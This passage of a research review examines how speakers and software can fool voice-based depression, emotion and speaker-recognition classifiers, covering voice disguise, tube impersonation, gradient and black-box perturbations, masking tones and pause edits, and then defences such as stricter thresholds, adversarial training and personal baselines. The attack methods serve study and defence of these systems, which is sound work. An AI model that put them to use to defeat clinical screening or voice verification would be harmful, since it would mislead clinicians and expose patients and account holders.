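| Stage whisper | 46–100% | 79–100% | 38–100% | 0% |
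| Low or high robot voice | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The overly happy voice was the only one of these that often misled every type of classifier. The speaker used a high pitch and a broad smile, as if talking to a kitten. A depressed person trying to sound well might exaggerate in a similar way, and the result shows that such a voice can greatly change a modern network's output. But the raised pitch probably caused the errors, and pitch separates men from women much better than it separates depressed people from healthy ones.

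The robot voices had no effect, perhaps because the man did not produce the voice he was aiming for. When he tried to speak like a high-pitched robot, his average pitch was lower than in his normal voice.

The woman was much less successful. The SVM labelled her correctly in at least 96% of clips in every condition, and WavLM nearly always did so when she used only her voice. Some of the other networks made more mistakes about her, but one version of M5 labelled even her normal voice as male in 75% of clips, so its mistakes in the other conditions aren't good evidence of disguise. With one speaker of each sex and about two dozen clips per condition, the experiment can't show whether men find this easier than women or whether this man was just better at it than this woman.

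Whispering had opposite effects on two versions of M5. The version trained on 100 hours of audiobooks labelled 96% of the whispered clips as female, whoever was speaking. The version trained on 960 hours, which included the same 100, labelled every whispered clip as male. A speaker who had practised whispering on one version would usually have got the opposite result from the other. Whispering removes the vibration of the vocal folds, and such speech was probably rare in the training data of both versions.

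Some of the successful disguises also made speech hard to understand. A speech recogniser had a word error rate of 31% on the man's normal voice, 51% on his overly happy voice and 89% on his whisper. A patient who whispered throughout a check-in might get a different score, but a product that also analyses words would have few correctly transcribed words to analyse, and a clinician would wonder why the patient was whispering.

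Van Bemmel compared these disguises with perturbations that software computes to mislead a particular network. The perturbations cut the targeted network's accuracy to below 1%, which no vocal change did consistently. But they hardly affected the SVM, whose accuracy was 87 to 92% on the altered recordings and 88 to 94% on the originals. The same SVM's accuracy on the man's voice fell from 100% to zero when he whispered or sounded happy. A tiny computed change can exploit a network's weaknesses without altering average pitch or loudness much, but people usually alter both when they change their voice.

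### Speaking through a tube

*Tubes Among Us* describes an attack called Mystique, in which a person speaks through a plastic pipe to pass for someone else. A tube of length L and diameter d, open at both ends, resonates at about

f = c ÷ (2 × (L + 0.8d))

and at multiples of that frequency, where c is the speed of sound. A pipe 40.6 cm long and 3.45 cm wide resonates at about 400 Hz, 800 Hz and so on. One 154 cm long and 5.2 cm wide resonates at about 110 Hz. The tube acts as a second filter after the vocal tract, strengthening harmonics near its own resonances and weakening the rest. This also shifts the pitch that software estimates, although the vocal folds may be vibrating as usual.

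The attacker first records a few sentences. A program simulates how they would sound through tubes of many sizes, submits the results to the speaker identification system and looks for sizes that raise the score for the chosen victim. The attacker then buys or prints a matching tube and speaks through it live. The attacker doesn't need a recording of the victim. Software helps choose the tube but doesn't edit the speech that the system finally receives.

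In simulations with up to two connected tubes, an average speaker could pass for about 500 of the 7,205 people enrolled in one system. Seven men and seven women then read 50 sentences through three real tubes. On average, 61.6% of the impersonations that the simulation had predicted for those tubes also worked with live speech, and the rate ranged from 35% to 78% across volunteers. These percentages leave out everyone the simulation couldn't match, so they don't measure an attacker's chance of passing for a chosen person. Men rarely passed for women or women for men.

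Twelve of the volunteers also tried to imitate celebrities without a tube, after watching videos of them for 5 to 20 minutes. They succeeded in 14 of 225 attempts, or 6.2%, and two of the volunteers accounted for 11 of the 14. Professional impersonators can do better; the two in the Finnish study fooled both software and listeners with some of the eight public figures they mimicked.

The researchers argue that the tubes work because the system's training data contained nothing like them. The gap between the system's two highest-scoring candidates was smaller for tube recordings than for normal ones, and this lower confidence fits their explanation. Tests of programs that detect fake speech also fit it. When the team set the best of these programs to accept all natural recordings, it also accepted 77% of the tube recordings. After retraining on other people's speech played through tubes, it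 accepted only 19%. A second detector accepted 34% after similar retraining, but 68% if the training data left out the three tubes used in the test, so it had learned to detect particular tubes better than tubes in general.

A neural classifier can therefore fail on an unedited recording of a live human voice if the voice is unlike those in its training data. The attack has practical limits. The volunteers spoke in a soundproofed setup, and 63% of listeners' ratings described the tube recordings as unnatural. A patient could hardly use a tube in front of a doctor, but could use one unseen with a phone app.

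### Does the comparison with depression hold?

Yang and colleagues adopt the phonetician Nolan's account that a voice results from the physical constraints of the vocal tract and the speaker's choices. Identity depends heavily on the constraints. The more consistent signs of depression, such as slow speech and long pauses, depend more on movement and timing, which people can partly control. If speakers can mislead software about their identity, which is closely tied to anatomy, they should find it easier to mislead it about depression.

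That argument is weaker for people who are actually depressed. The people disguising their voices were ordinary volunteers reading short texts, whereas depression may slow the movements a patient would need to speed up. The Finnish recordings are also weak evidence about control of timing, because speaking rate hardly changed.

The other main difference is that someone avoiding recognition has an easier task, because they can change their voice in any direction as long as they change it enough. The Finnish team's statistical model reflects this by ignoring whether pitch rose or fell. For women on the x-vector system, each hertz of change was associated with a score about 0.11 points lower, so the model predicts a drop of about 2.2 points whether pitch rises or falls by 20 Hz. If a depression classifier associates low pitch with depression, raising pitch would help someone hide their depression,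 but lowering it would make them seem more depressed. A depressed adult who imitated a child might avoid recognition but still sound unlike any healthy adult in the training data.

Impersonation is the hardest task because the speaker has to match one particular voice. Someone concealing depression only has to sound like one of the many healthy people the classifier labels as not depressed. Concealment should therefore be harder than disguise but easier than impersonation. The success rates for disguise and impersonation are too far apart to give a useful estimate for concealment.

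Gender is a closer parallel, since the speaker has to move from one large group into another. In the audiobook recordings van Bemmel used for training, women's pitch averaged 206 Hz and men's 132 Hz, a gap of 7.7 semitones. In Scherer's study, the gap between higher-risk young people and the others was 1.1 semitones, so a speaker would have to change their pitch far less to cross it. But pitch is a poor way to tell such close groups apart, and a well-trained classifier should give more weight to other features, some of which the speaker may be unable to change.

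The tube results are harder to apply. With 7,205 enrolled voices, a system that no longer recognises the speaker has thousands of possible wrong matches. A depression classifier may have only two possible results, so an equally disruptive change could leave the result the same, correct an existing mistake or cause a new one. A tube also doesn't shorten pauses, so it would probably have little effect on a classifier that relied on timing. Its effect on one that used embeddings would probably be unpredictable. No published study appears to have tested this.

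Depression software that analyses a new patient has no sample of their normal voice to compare the recording with, so it can't distinguish a naturally lively person from a normally quiet one putting on a lively voice. Speaker verification doesn't have this weakness, because a bank has a sample of the customer's normal voice and can detect that a caller sounds different.

These experiments apply most directly to people who only want to spoil the measurement. Like someone avoiding recognition, they don't need to push the result in a particular direction. A whisper or a silly voice might be enough, although the classifier could still flag them as depressed.

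## Attacks that alter the recording with software

Software can mislead a classifier through changes that listeners barely notice, whereas anyone can hear when a speaker whispers or puts on a silly voice. Some researchers have instead used software to make changes closer to what a speaker could do unaided, such as talking faster or pausing less.

### How a program computes a perturbation

Training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. To do this, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. An attacker with a copy of the trained network can keep the weights fixed, calculate in the same way how small changes to the recording would affect the loss, and alter the recording to raise it.

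The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original recording, J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is its gradient, which contains one number for each sample of the recording. A positive number means that raising that sample slightly would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every sample moves up or down by the same small amount, ε. Stronger versions take many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any sample that has moved more than ε from its original value.

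Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, applied this method to software that analyses how people speak rather than what they say. They knew of no earlier attacks on such software. They took acted conversations from the IEMOCAP collection and cut or padded each clip to six seconds (96,000 samples).

Long recordings help the attacker because tiny changes to many samples add up. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n samples by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. If the attack changes every sample by ε, always in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.015, n = 96,000 and an invented m of 0.001, that is 1.44. Random noise of the same strength would raise the total at some samples and lower it at others, so it would typically move the total by only about ε × m × √n, or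 0.005. The computed change therefore has about 300 times the effect of the noise, although the two might sound equally faint.

Gong and Poellabauer trained two networks to tell angry speech from sad speech. One of them, WaveRNN, processes a recording in order, and its gradient faded almost to zero for the early part of each clip. The researchers therefore computed the perturbations on the other network, WaveCNN, and tested them on both. With ε at 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, WaveCNN's error rate rose from 15% to 42.5% and WaveRNN's from 16% to 48%, where guessing would give 50%. The two networks' early layers had the same design, which probably helped the attack work on WaveRNN too.

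Ten people then listened to five clips with slightly stronger perturbations. They identified the emotion correctly every time and judged all the clips to be natural speech.

### Searching without a gradient

An attacker without a copy of the network can't calculate its gradient, but may be able to submit altered recordings and look at the results. Facchinetti and colleagues compared seven attacks, two of which were black-box attacks of this kind. Both alter the spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment.

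PixelAttack changes a few points of the grid. It generates many candidate changes, keeps those that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and combines them to make new candidates. BoundaryAttack starts from a version so distorted that the classifier gets it wrong. It then moves back towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. It needs only the classifier's label, not a score.

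The team trained separate networks on German, Italian and English collections of acted speech. Each network chose among five emotions, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The percentages in the table show accuracy after each attack.

| Attack | Method | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | One gradient step | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% |
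| Basic iterative | Many small gradient steps | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| DeepFool | Heads for the nearest point where the label changes | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| JSMA | Uses the gradient to pick the few points that matter most | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| PixelAttack | Searches for changes to a few points, without a gradient | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
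| BoundaryAttack | Starts from an error and works back, without a gradient | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% |

Most of the attacks made the networks less accurate than guessing, because they push a network away from the correct label. PixelAttack did less damage, but it changed at most ten of the 33,408 points in each spectrogram. On the German clips, BoundaryAttack did better than every gradient method except JSMA. Keeping a network secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can query it many times.

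Some of these changes were noticeable. In the German test, the fast gradient sign method worked best with an ε of 1.25 standard deviations of the spectrogram's values. When the team converted altered spectrograms back into sound, listeners could usually tell that the recordings had been altered because the volume had dropped.

Two other choices limit how far the results apply to products. The team removed anger from all three collections, partly to balance the number of clips per emotion, so none of the networks had to recognise it. They also didn't separate the actors in the training data from those in the test data, which may have raised the networks' accuracy on the unaltered recordings.

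### Tests on pretrained speech networks

Both studies attacked fairly small networks that the researchers had trained themselves. Newer classifiers often build on large pretrained networks, as Kintsugi's released model does with Whisper.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) tests emotion classifiers based on the pretrained networks wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. The classifiers sort recordings from the IEMOCAP dataset into four emotions. Each attack takes 50 steps, compared with Gong and Poellabauer's two, and keeps the perturbation at least 30 decibels weaker than the recording, or at most a thousandth of its energy. One attack shapes the perturbation to suit human hearing, and two others are adapted to the defence under test. All the attacks alter digital files, not sound in a room.

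*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found that attacks can transfer between such networks. Perturbations designed for a speech recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 also disrupted one based on HuBERT, though transfer in the other direction was weaker. The experiment measured transcription errors, so the results may differ for emotion. Van Bemmel's perturbations barely affected a much simpler gender classifier, so attacks probably transfer best between networks that have learned similar features. If so, an attacker may be able to find weaknesses in a product based on a public network by studying that network.

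### Playing a sound beside the speaker

A person talking to a smart speaker has no chance to edit the recording afterward. In *Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion*, Testa, Xiao and colleagues (2023) designed a device, DARE-GP, that plays a sound while the person talks. It tries to hide the person's emotion from whatever classifier the provider might use, while still letting the smart speaker understand commands.

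The sound is a mixture of three tones between 100 and 4,000 Hz, each lasting 2.5 to 4 seconds. A program prepares it in advance with a genetic search. It starts with a set of candidate mixtures, plays each over recorded speech in software, and calculates

fitness = deception × transcription

The deception score measures how far the mixture lowers a stand-in classifier's confidence in the correct emotion, with a bonus for each clip it misclassifies. The transcription score ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 if a speech recogniser mistranscribes any clip in the sample. The program multiplies the two scores to get the fitness, so tones loud enough to drown out the words have a fitness of 0 however well they hide the emotion.

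The program keeps the best mixtures, swaps settings between them, alters some at random and repeats. Testa and colleagues ran it for 40 generations on the acted clips in RAVDESS. They then ran it for ten more generations on a tenth of the clips from TESS, a collection recorded by two actresses, to tailor the tones to those voices.

The team tested the tones on other clips of the same actresses, using seven classifiers that had played no part in the search. An attempt counted as a success if a classifier that had been right about a clip became wrong and the recogniser still transcribed the words correctly. The tones succeeded 67 to 69% of the time against five of the classifiers and 85% against the least accurate one. They succeeded only 30% of the time against the classifier based on wav2vec, which was the closest of the seven to current designs and had been right about 96% of unaltered clips.

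The fast gradient sign method scored zero in the same comparison. It fooled the classifiers on more than 90% of clips when the changes existed only as acoustic features, but once the team turned those features back into sound, the speech was too garbled to transcribe.

DARE-GP doesn't let users choose which emotion the classifier reports. When the tones fooled the wav2vec classifier, it labeled the speech "happy" about half the time and "angry" more than a quarter of the time. With another classifier, over two thirds of the mistakes were "angry" or "surprised". A sad user might hide their sadness but be labeled angry.

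Testa and colleagues also tried the tones in a real room. They played the tones from a small loudspeaker placed against an Amazon Echo or Echo Dot, and played the actresses' clips from a second loudspeaker up to 9 feet away. They then downloaded the devices' recordings and measured how often the tones succeeded. On the Echo Dot, the success rate fell from 81% at 1 foot to 71% at 9 feet, and the word error rate stayed below 2%. The tones reached at most 50 decibels in a room with background noise of 46 decibels.

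Contact with the device seems to have been important. The team believes the vibrations passed through its casing, so its microphones couldn't filter out the tones as noise from one direction. In the last test, a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, listened for the word "Alexa" and then started the tones. It took about 0.15 seconds to respond, and the success rate was 74%, compared with 76% in the same test without the Raspberry Pi.

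These tests show that quiet, carefully chosen sound from a device can defeat some classifiers without altering the speaker's voice. However, no live person spoke in any of the tests, and two actresses reading set phrases can't represent ordinary users. The results also don't show whether Amazon runs an emotion classifier on its customers' commands.

### Shifting pitch and tempo with a phone app

Speakers can change their own pitch and tempo. In *Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses*, Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues (2025) used the pitch and tempo controls in a phone app called Up Tempo to alter clips from three collections of acted speech. They gave the altered clips to a small neural network of their own and to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. They conclude that both models consistently failed to infer the emotion.

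Their tables don't support the word "consistently". The tables list answers for 160 clips from five actors, with pitch and tempo set at random. The totals below count the answers that match the original label.

| Edit | Clips | Small network correct | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch only | 52 | 22 (42%) | 11 (21%) |
| Tempo only | 53 | 11 (21%) | 10 (19%) |
| Both | 55 | 9 (16%) | 7 (13%) |
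| All | 160 | 42 (26%) | 28 (18%) |

Guessing among six or seven emotions would be right 14 to 17% of the time, so GPT-4o did about as well as chance. But the tables don't include answers for the unedited clips, so they don't show how much of its failure came from the editing. The audio-language models in Chen's tests did poorly even on unedited acted speech, so GPT-4o may have been wrong about many of these clips even without the edits.

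The evidence that the edits lowered accuracy is stronger for the small network, which classified 97% of clips correctly in an ordinary test but only 26% after the edits. Even if 97% overstates its usual accuracy, the drop is too large to dismiss.

Some of the entries also look unreliable. For one actor, the six rows for happiness have the same settings and the same answers from both models as the six for neutral speech, which suggests a copying mistake. Another table lists two different GPT-4o answers for the same emotion, actor and settings, so either the model's answers varied between attempts or the table contains another error.

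In the tables, the network was right about twice as often when only the pitch had changed as when only the tempo had. With this many clips, chance would rarely produce such a gap, but many of the clips are versions of the same few performances, so the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest.

The pattern is clearer in one actress's neutral performance, which the team altered in regular steps. At what appears to be normal speed, the network classified the recording as "neutral" for all four pitch shifts. At 60% of normal speed, it classified the recording as "sad" at all five pitch settings. The network seems to have learned to associate slow speech with sadness, as people do.

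Speakers may not be able to make the same changes themselves. The random pitch shifts ranged from 5.7 to 10.9 units in either direction, presumably semitones. Even the smallest shift is larger than the average amount by which Pisanski's men raised their own pitch, and those men could barely lower it at all. A drop of 8 semitones would take the average man in that study to about 77 Hz, lower than bass singers typically go.

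The tempo changes are more realistic. They ranged from about 60% to 143% of normal speed, or about 2.4 to 5.7 syllables per second for someone who usually says 4. Many people could probably talk that slowly or quickly for a sentence or two.

Even so, an app and a person change a voice in different ways. Simple pitch controls often shift the formants along with the pitch, as if the speaker's vocal tract had shrunk or grown. If Up Tempo does this, a rise of 8 semitones would raise every formant by 59%, whereas the men in Pisanski's study changed their formant spacing by about 5%. A tempo control stretches sounds and silences equally, so pauses take up the same share of the recording. A person who slows down may mostly add pauses, which would change the output of a classifier that relied on that share, while the app's edit would not.

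### Searching for a misleading melody

Soumik and colleagues chose their settings at random or in regular steps. A program can instead search for the settings that work best. Soumik and colleagues briefly describe SMACK, a 2023 attack that alters prosody to mislead voice-controlled systems. SMACK combines a genetic search with estimates of the gradient. An attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one setting, such as the pitch of a word, and measuring how much the output changes.

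SMACK was designed to get past defences against earlier attacks. A defence that looks for faint added noise may miss an unusual melody, since those also occur in normal speech. This also makes SMACK closer than added noise to what a speaker could do unaided. But SMACK targeted voice-controlled systems, not emotion or depression classifiers. A speaker copying one of its melodies would also have to match the pitch and timing closely enough to keep the effect.

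### Adding and removing pauses

The closest experiment on pauses concerns dementia, not depression. In *Towards Interpretability of Speech Pause in Dementia Detection Using Adversarial Learning*, Zhu, Tran and colleagues (2021) studied WavBERT, a classifier that checks people's descriptions of a picture for signs of Alzheimer's disease.

WavBERT transcribes the recording, then uses a language model to classify the text. In one version, it marks long pauses with full stops and shorter ones with commas. Zhu and colleagues changed only these punctuation marks and left the recording itself unchanged.

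For each transcript, their program tried every possible change to a single mark and chose the one that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. This cut average accuracy from 82–83% to 70–72%. Further changes, up to 20 per transcript, reduced accuracy much more.

The table shows which single change worked best in the version with full stops and commas. It covers ten training runs, so each person's transcript counts several times.

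| Most effective change | People with Alzheimer's, to look healthy | Healthy people, to look ill |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a long pause | 180 | 0 |
| Add a long pause | 38 | 334 |
| Delete a short pause | 57 | 9 |
| Add a short pause | 34 | 1 |
| Make a pause longer or shorter | 41 | 16 |

The program nearly always moved healthy transcripts furthest towards Alzheimer's by adding a long pause. Deleting a long pause was the best way to hide the disease in only about half of the cases, and in some cases the best way was to add a pause. Someone who tried to sound healthy just by pausing less could therefore miss the change that would have helped most.

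The classifier was also especially sensitive to pauses between "is" and another verb, as in "mother is … washing dishes". In the training data, only people with Alzheimer's made long pauses there. A speaker is unlikely to guess this rule, and one who did would have to keep it in mind while describing the picture.

The classifier also reacted to things that speakers don't control. Some of the influential pauses were around the interviewer's words, and others were next to nonsense such as "othing tote", which the transcription software had produced by mistake. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the classifier's ability to interpret pauses is limited.

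Skipping a pause in speech could change the transcript more than deleting a comma does, because the speaker might also run the words together and the software might then transcribe them differently. The program also received the classifier's confidence after every trial, which gave it far more information than an ordinary speaker would have. A depression classifier that measures only the total length of pauses, and not their position, would be easier to influence by pausing less.

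### What a speaker could reproduce

Experiments that edit recordings show which changes a classifier is sensitive to, but speakers can use only the changes they can make with their own voice. That rules out gradient-based perturbations, changes to isolated points in a spectrogram, and the extra tones that DARE-GP adds.

Changing the timing of speech is the most promising way for a speaker to fool a classifier. Soumik's network was more sensitive to tempo than to pitch, Zhu's classifier was sensitive to pauses, and Reilly's volunteers could change their speaking rate. But none of these studies tested whether live speakers could fool a classifier.

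Changing the voice's resonance is less promising. Testa and colleagues compared DARE-GP with an edit that rescales the frequencies of speech, much as a longer or shorter vocal tract would. Across the seven classifiers, this edit fooled the classifier and kept the words intelligible in 19 to 46% of clips. A program can also rescale a voice much further than most speakers can.

A classifier can also withstand moderate changes of voice and still be easy to attack with software. Facchinetti's team made copies of their clips with the pitch shifted by up to 3 semitones and the speed changed by up to 25%. They seem to have included these copies in both the training and test data. The networks still got about 90% right on the ordinary test, but failed almost completely under attack. The comparison isn't quite fair, because altered copies of a single performance may have appeared in both sets, which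 would have made the ordinary test easier.

A software edit can also affect a classifier less than a speaker could. Software can raise the pitch of a recording without changing its loudness, whereas a speaker who raises their pitch may also get louder. A classifier that is unaffected by the edited pitch might still be affected by the extra loudness.

None of these experiments attacked a depression classifier. Facchinetti and colleagues only raise the hypothetical danger that an attack could make a depressed patient appear healthy, leaving the patient without enough treatment. Researchers could test Kintsugi's released model on edited speech. Modest tempo changes would be more informative than tiny perturbations. If slowing healthy people's recordings by 10 or 20% raised their depression scores, it would be worth asking the same people to speak more slowly.

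## Ways to make classifiers harder to fool, and how to test them

Developers who expect speakers to disguise their mood can change the classifier, collect other kinds of evidence or record people for longer. Most of these defences also affect people who aren't trying to fool the classifier, usually by causing more false alarms or requiring more personal data.

### Moving the threshold

The simplest defence is to assume that some speakers will lower their scores and to set a stricter threshold. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the problem as a game between two players. Jury chooses a classifier. Contestant knows the classifier and can change their features before Jury applies it, but each change has a cost. Contestant will go from features x to features x′ if

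benefit of the better result > c(x, x′)

where c is the cost of that change. Jury looks for the classifier that will be most accurate about people's original features once everyone has made the changes that are worth making. In speech, the cost would include effort, attention and the risk of sounding odd.

In an invented example, a depression classifier gives healthy speakers normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Depressed speakers' scores have a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. The classifier flags scores above 1.0, and speakers find it worthwhile to shift their score by up to 0.6 in either direction. A developer who expects concealment lowers the threshold by the same 0.6, to 0.4.

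| Share of speakers flagged | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, speaking naturally | 84% | 95% |
| Depressed, hiding it | 66% | 84% |
| Healthy, speaking naturally | 16% | 34% |
| Healthy, feigning depression | 34% | 58% |

The stricter threshold fully offsets the concealment, but it wrongly flags more healthy people near the threshold. Among 1,000 people, 86 of them depressed, it would catch 16 more depressed people who were hiding their condition and flag about 170 more healthy people who spoke naturally. Those 170 would have to sound more cheerful than usual to get a correct result. The stricter threshold also makes it easier to feign depression.

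The benefit of changing the threshold depends on how many people hide their depression. If only one depressed speaker in ten did so, concealment would lower overall sensitivity from 84% to 82% at the original threshold. Recovering those two percentage points would not justify more than doubling the false alarms.

Real classifiers use many features, which makes the best response harder to find. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods that come close to the best possible accuracy, but only when the effort needed to change the features follows certain patterns. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always find even a rule that small adjustments wouldn't improve. Developers of voice classifiers have a more basic problem because nobody has measured how much effort different changes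 of voice take.

A clinic could leave the threshold unchanged and interview some of the people the software clears. This kind of "audit risk" is the missing lever in the title of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026). If all the depressed speakers in the invented example hid their condition, the original threshold would clear about 800 of the 1,000 people. Interviewing a random tenth of those cleared would take 80 interviews and reach about three of the 30 depressed people the software missed.

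### Training against small changes to a recording

In adversarial training, a program repeatedly finds changes to recordings that fool a network, then adjusts the network to label the altered recordings correctly. Latif, Rana and Qadir (2018) tried an early form of this in *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, using a classifier that separated positive from negative emotions. Their attack added faint noise from a café, a meeting or a station. On the IEMOCAP recordings, this raised the error rate from 44% to as much as 67%.

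Adversarial training on noisy examples reduced the errors considerably, while adding random noise to the training data helped only a little. Cleaning the recordings first with a second network worked best, with error rates of 46 to 49%. Latif and colleagues note that both adversarial training and the cleaning network require the developer to know the type of attack in advance. The classifier was also weak from the start, since guessing between two emotions would be wrong 50% of the time.

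*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* describes a newer defence for classifiers built on large pretrained networks. It first retrains the network on 100 hours of unlabelled speech so that perturbations change the numbers in each of its layers as little as possible, while ordinary recordings still produce nearly the same numbers as before. It then adjusts the small classifier on top so that recordings lie further from the boundaries between labels. An attack can't change the label if

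distance the perturbation moves the recording < distance to the nearest boundary

with both distances measured in the numbers that the classifier receives. The table shows accuracy on four emotions from IEMOCAP. The researchers counted a clip as correct under attack only if the classifier got it right in all four attacks they tried.

| Network and defence | Unaltered recordings | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
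| WavLM, no defence | 71.2% | 1.3% |
| WavLM, new defence | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| HuBERT, no defence | 68.9% | 0.9% |
| HuBERT, new defence | 65.5% | 32.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0, no defence | 67.5% | 0.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, new defence | 64.0% | 29.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, full adversarial training | 62.6% | 38.7% |

The improvement is large, but the defended classifiers still fail on about two thirds of the clips. For comparison, a program that always gave the same answer would be right 25% of the time if the four emotions were equally common, and no attack could change its answer. Emotion recognition was also the least protected of the paper's four tasks, which included recognising spoken keywords and identifying speakers.

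The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered recordings by about 3.5 percentage points. Preparing a network takes 18.9 hours on one graphics processor, and each task adds another 0.37 hours. Full adversarial training takes 10.7 hours per task, so the defence takes less computing time for a developer with two or more tasks.

None of this necessarily protects against a person who talks differently. If someone repeats a sentence slightly faster, the two sound waves soon fall out of step. The difference between two unrelated waves of equal energy has about twice the energy of either one. The experiment's limit was a thousandth of the recording's energy, so this difference is about 2,000 times the limit.

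Retraining with a higher limit wouldn't solve the problem. Slow speech contains information about mood, unlike the faint perturbations that a network can safely be trained to ignore, so a network that ignored changes of speed would be harder to fool but worse at detecting depression. The researchers saw an extreme version of this trade-off when they stopped requiring ordinary recordings to keep nearly the same numbers. Perturbations then moved the numbers 93% less than in the undefended network, but accuracy on unaltered recordings fell by about 21 points.

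### Training on people who are pretending

A more direct defence is to record depressed people trying to sound well and healthy people trying to sound depressed, label the recordings with the speakers' real states, and add them to the training data. Nobody appears to have published a depression classifier trained this way. Retraining on realistic examples helped in the malware and tube experiments, but one of the tube detectors did much worse on tubes it hadn't encountered. A depression classifier might similarly learn to detect the kinds of pretending in its training data but miss others.

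Developers would need recordings of both depressed and healthy people following the same instructions. If only the depressed people tried to sound well, the classifier could learn to treat effortful cheerfulness as a sign of depression. It might then flag a healthy person who was trying to make a good impression on a new doctor.

This training can help only if pretended speech differs measurably from genuine speech. If a depressed person's cheerful voice produces the same measurements as a healthy person's ordinary voice, the classifier has to treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. Artificial speech, such as the examples Li and colleagues generated, could provide more training data cheaply, but its developers would first have to know how people sound when they hide depression.

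### Relying on features that are hard to control

Developers could give less weight to pauses, loudness and pitch and more to features such as jitter, shimmer and MFCCs. This weighting made the invented Classifier B harder to fool by concealment, but it also caused more false alarms.

The main difficulty is that the features people can't easily control are often only weakly related to depression. A classifier using a single feature with a correlation of 0.20 with being depressed, about as strong as the correlations Quatieri and Malyska found for voice quality, would be right about 58% of the time in a sample that was half depressed and half healthy. *Zero-shot personalization of speech foundation models for depressed mood monitoring* (Gerczuk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2023) examined pitch, timing and voice quality in recordings from 143 German speakers. It singles out pitch, the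 number of pauses, and the length and speed of the speech as related to mood, and speakers can at least partly control all of these.

Fine acoustic measurements such as shimmer also depend on the equipment. *Method Matters* warns that microphones and the compression used by services such as Zoom and WhatsApp alter the acoustic properties of a voice. A classifier that relies less on pause length and more on shimmer might be harder to fool but more sensitive to the caller's phone.

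Embeddings may help a classifier recognise the speaker instead of the illness. Features that speakers can't deliberately control can still be unstable, as the disguise experiments with MFCCs showed.

### Comparing speakers with their own past recordings

Software that knows how a person usually sounds can measure the change from that baseline:

change = (today's value − the speaker's usual value) ÷ the speaker's usual variation

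Suppose a woman usually says 5.0 syllables per second, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and today says 4.4. Her rate is normal for the general population but two standard deviations below her own average. A speaker who suddenly sounded much livelier than usual would also stand out.

Gerczuk and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this approach. Their participants recorded themselves three times a day for two weeks and rated how depressed they felt from 0 to 10. The team adjusted a version of wav2vec for each person, using questionnaires about depression, emotional skills and personality, along with details such as age and medication. They didn't use the person's past recordings, and they mention baseline samples only as a possibility for future work. They also describe earlier systems that need labelled speech from each patient before use.

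To measure whether the software tracked changes in mood, the team calculated the correlation between predicted and reported mood separately for each speaker. Adding personal information raised the average correlation from 0.299 to 0.373, and from 0.329 to 0.422 among patients with major depression. Predictions improved for 32 of the 48 patients and got worse for the other 16. People therefore seem to differ in how their mood affects their speech, but most of the variation in mood remained unexplained.

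Overall accuracy can mislead. Adding personal information to a simpler model cut its average error from 1.87 to 0.98 points on the mood scale, but raised its average correlation within speakers only from 0.132 to 0.143. Gerczuk and colleagues suspect that the model mainly adjusted its predictions to each person's general level of depression, which was already known from the questionnaires. Someone hiding their depression might also give misleading answers to those questionnaires, and the model would then adjust to false information.

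A baseline of past recordings has a similar weakness. If a patient was already depressed and faking a cheerful voice in the first recording, and has kept doing so, the software treats that voice as normal. If the performance always adds the same amount, m, to a feature, the comparison becomes (x + m) − (baseline + m), and m cancels out. The software would still detect a worsening mood, but not the depression that was there from the start. A speaker who aimed for the same cheerful sound regardless of mood could hide the worsening too.

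Speakers could also manipulate the baseline. Someone planning to hide depression later could sound dull at enrolment, and someone planning to feign it could sound unusually lively. A clinic would need to record the baseline when it had good reason to believe the person was well and had nothing to gain from pretending.

### Recording for longer, or without warning

Longer monitoring gives speakers more opportunities to slip, but averaging the results doesn't remove a consistent performance.

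People who choose when to record can also skip their worst days. In Gerczuk's study, the 48 patients missed 233 sessions and the 47 healthy participants missed 169. The difference is modest, and the patients may have been too unwell to record, but a monitoring app would lose some of its most important recordings whether or not they skipped sessions on purpose.

Unannounced recording would make it harder for speakers to prepare, but patients can't refuse a recording they don't know about, and those who found out later might become more guarded with their doctors. A clinic could instead ask patients to let an app record short samples at random times over a fixed period, such as a month. A very determined speaker could still keep up a performance for the whole month, and patients would give up a good deal of privacy.

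Even agreed monitoring may be stressful. If the strain affected people's voices, the software would measure some of the distress it had caused.

### Adding words, faces and physiology

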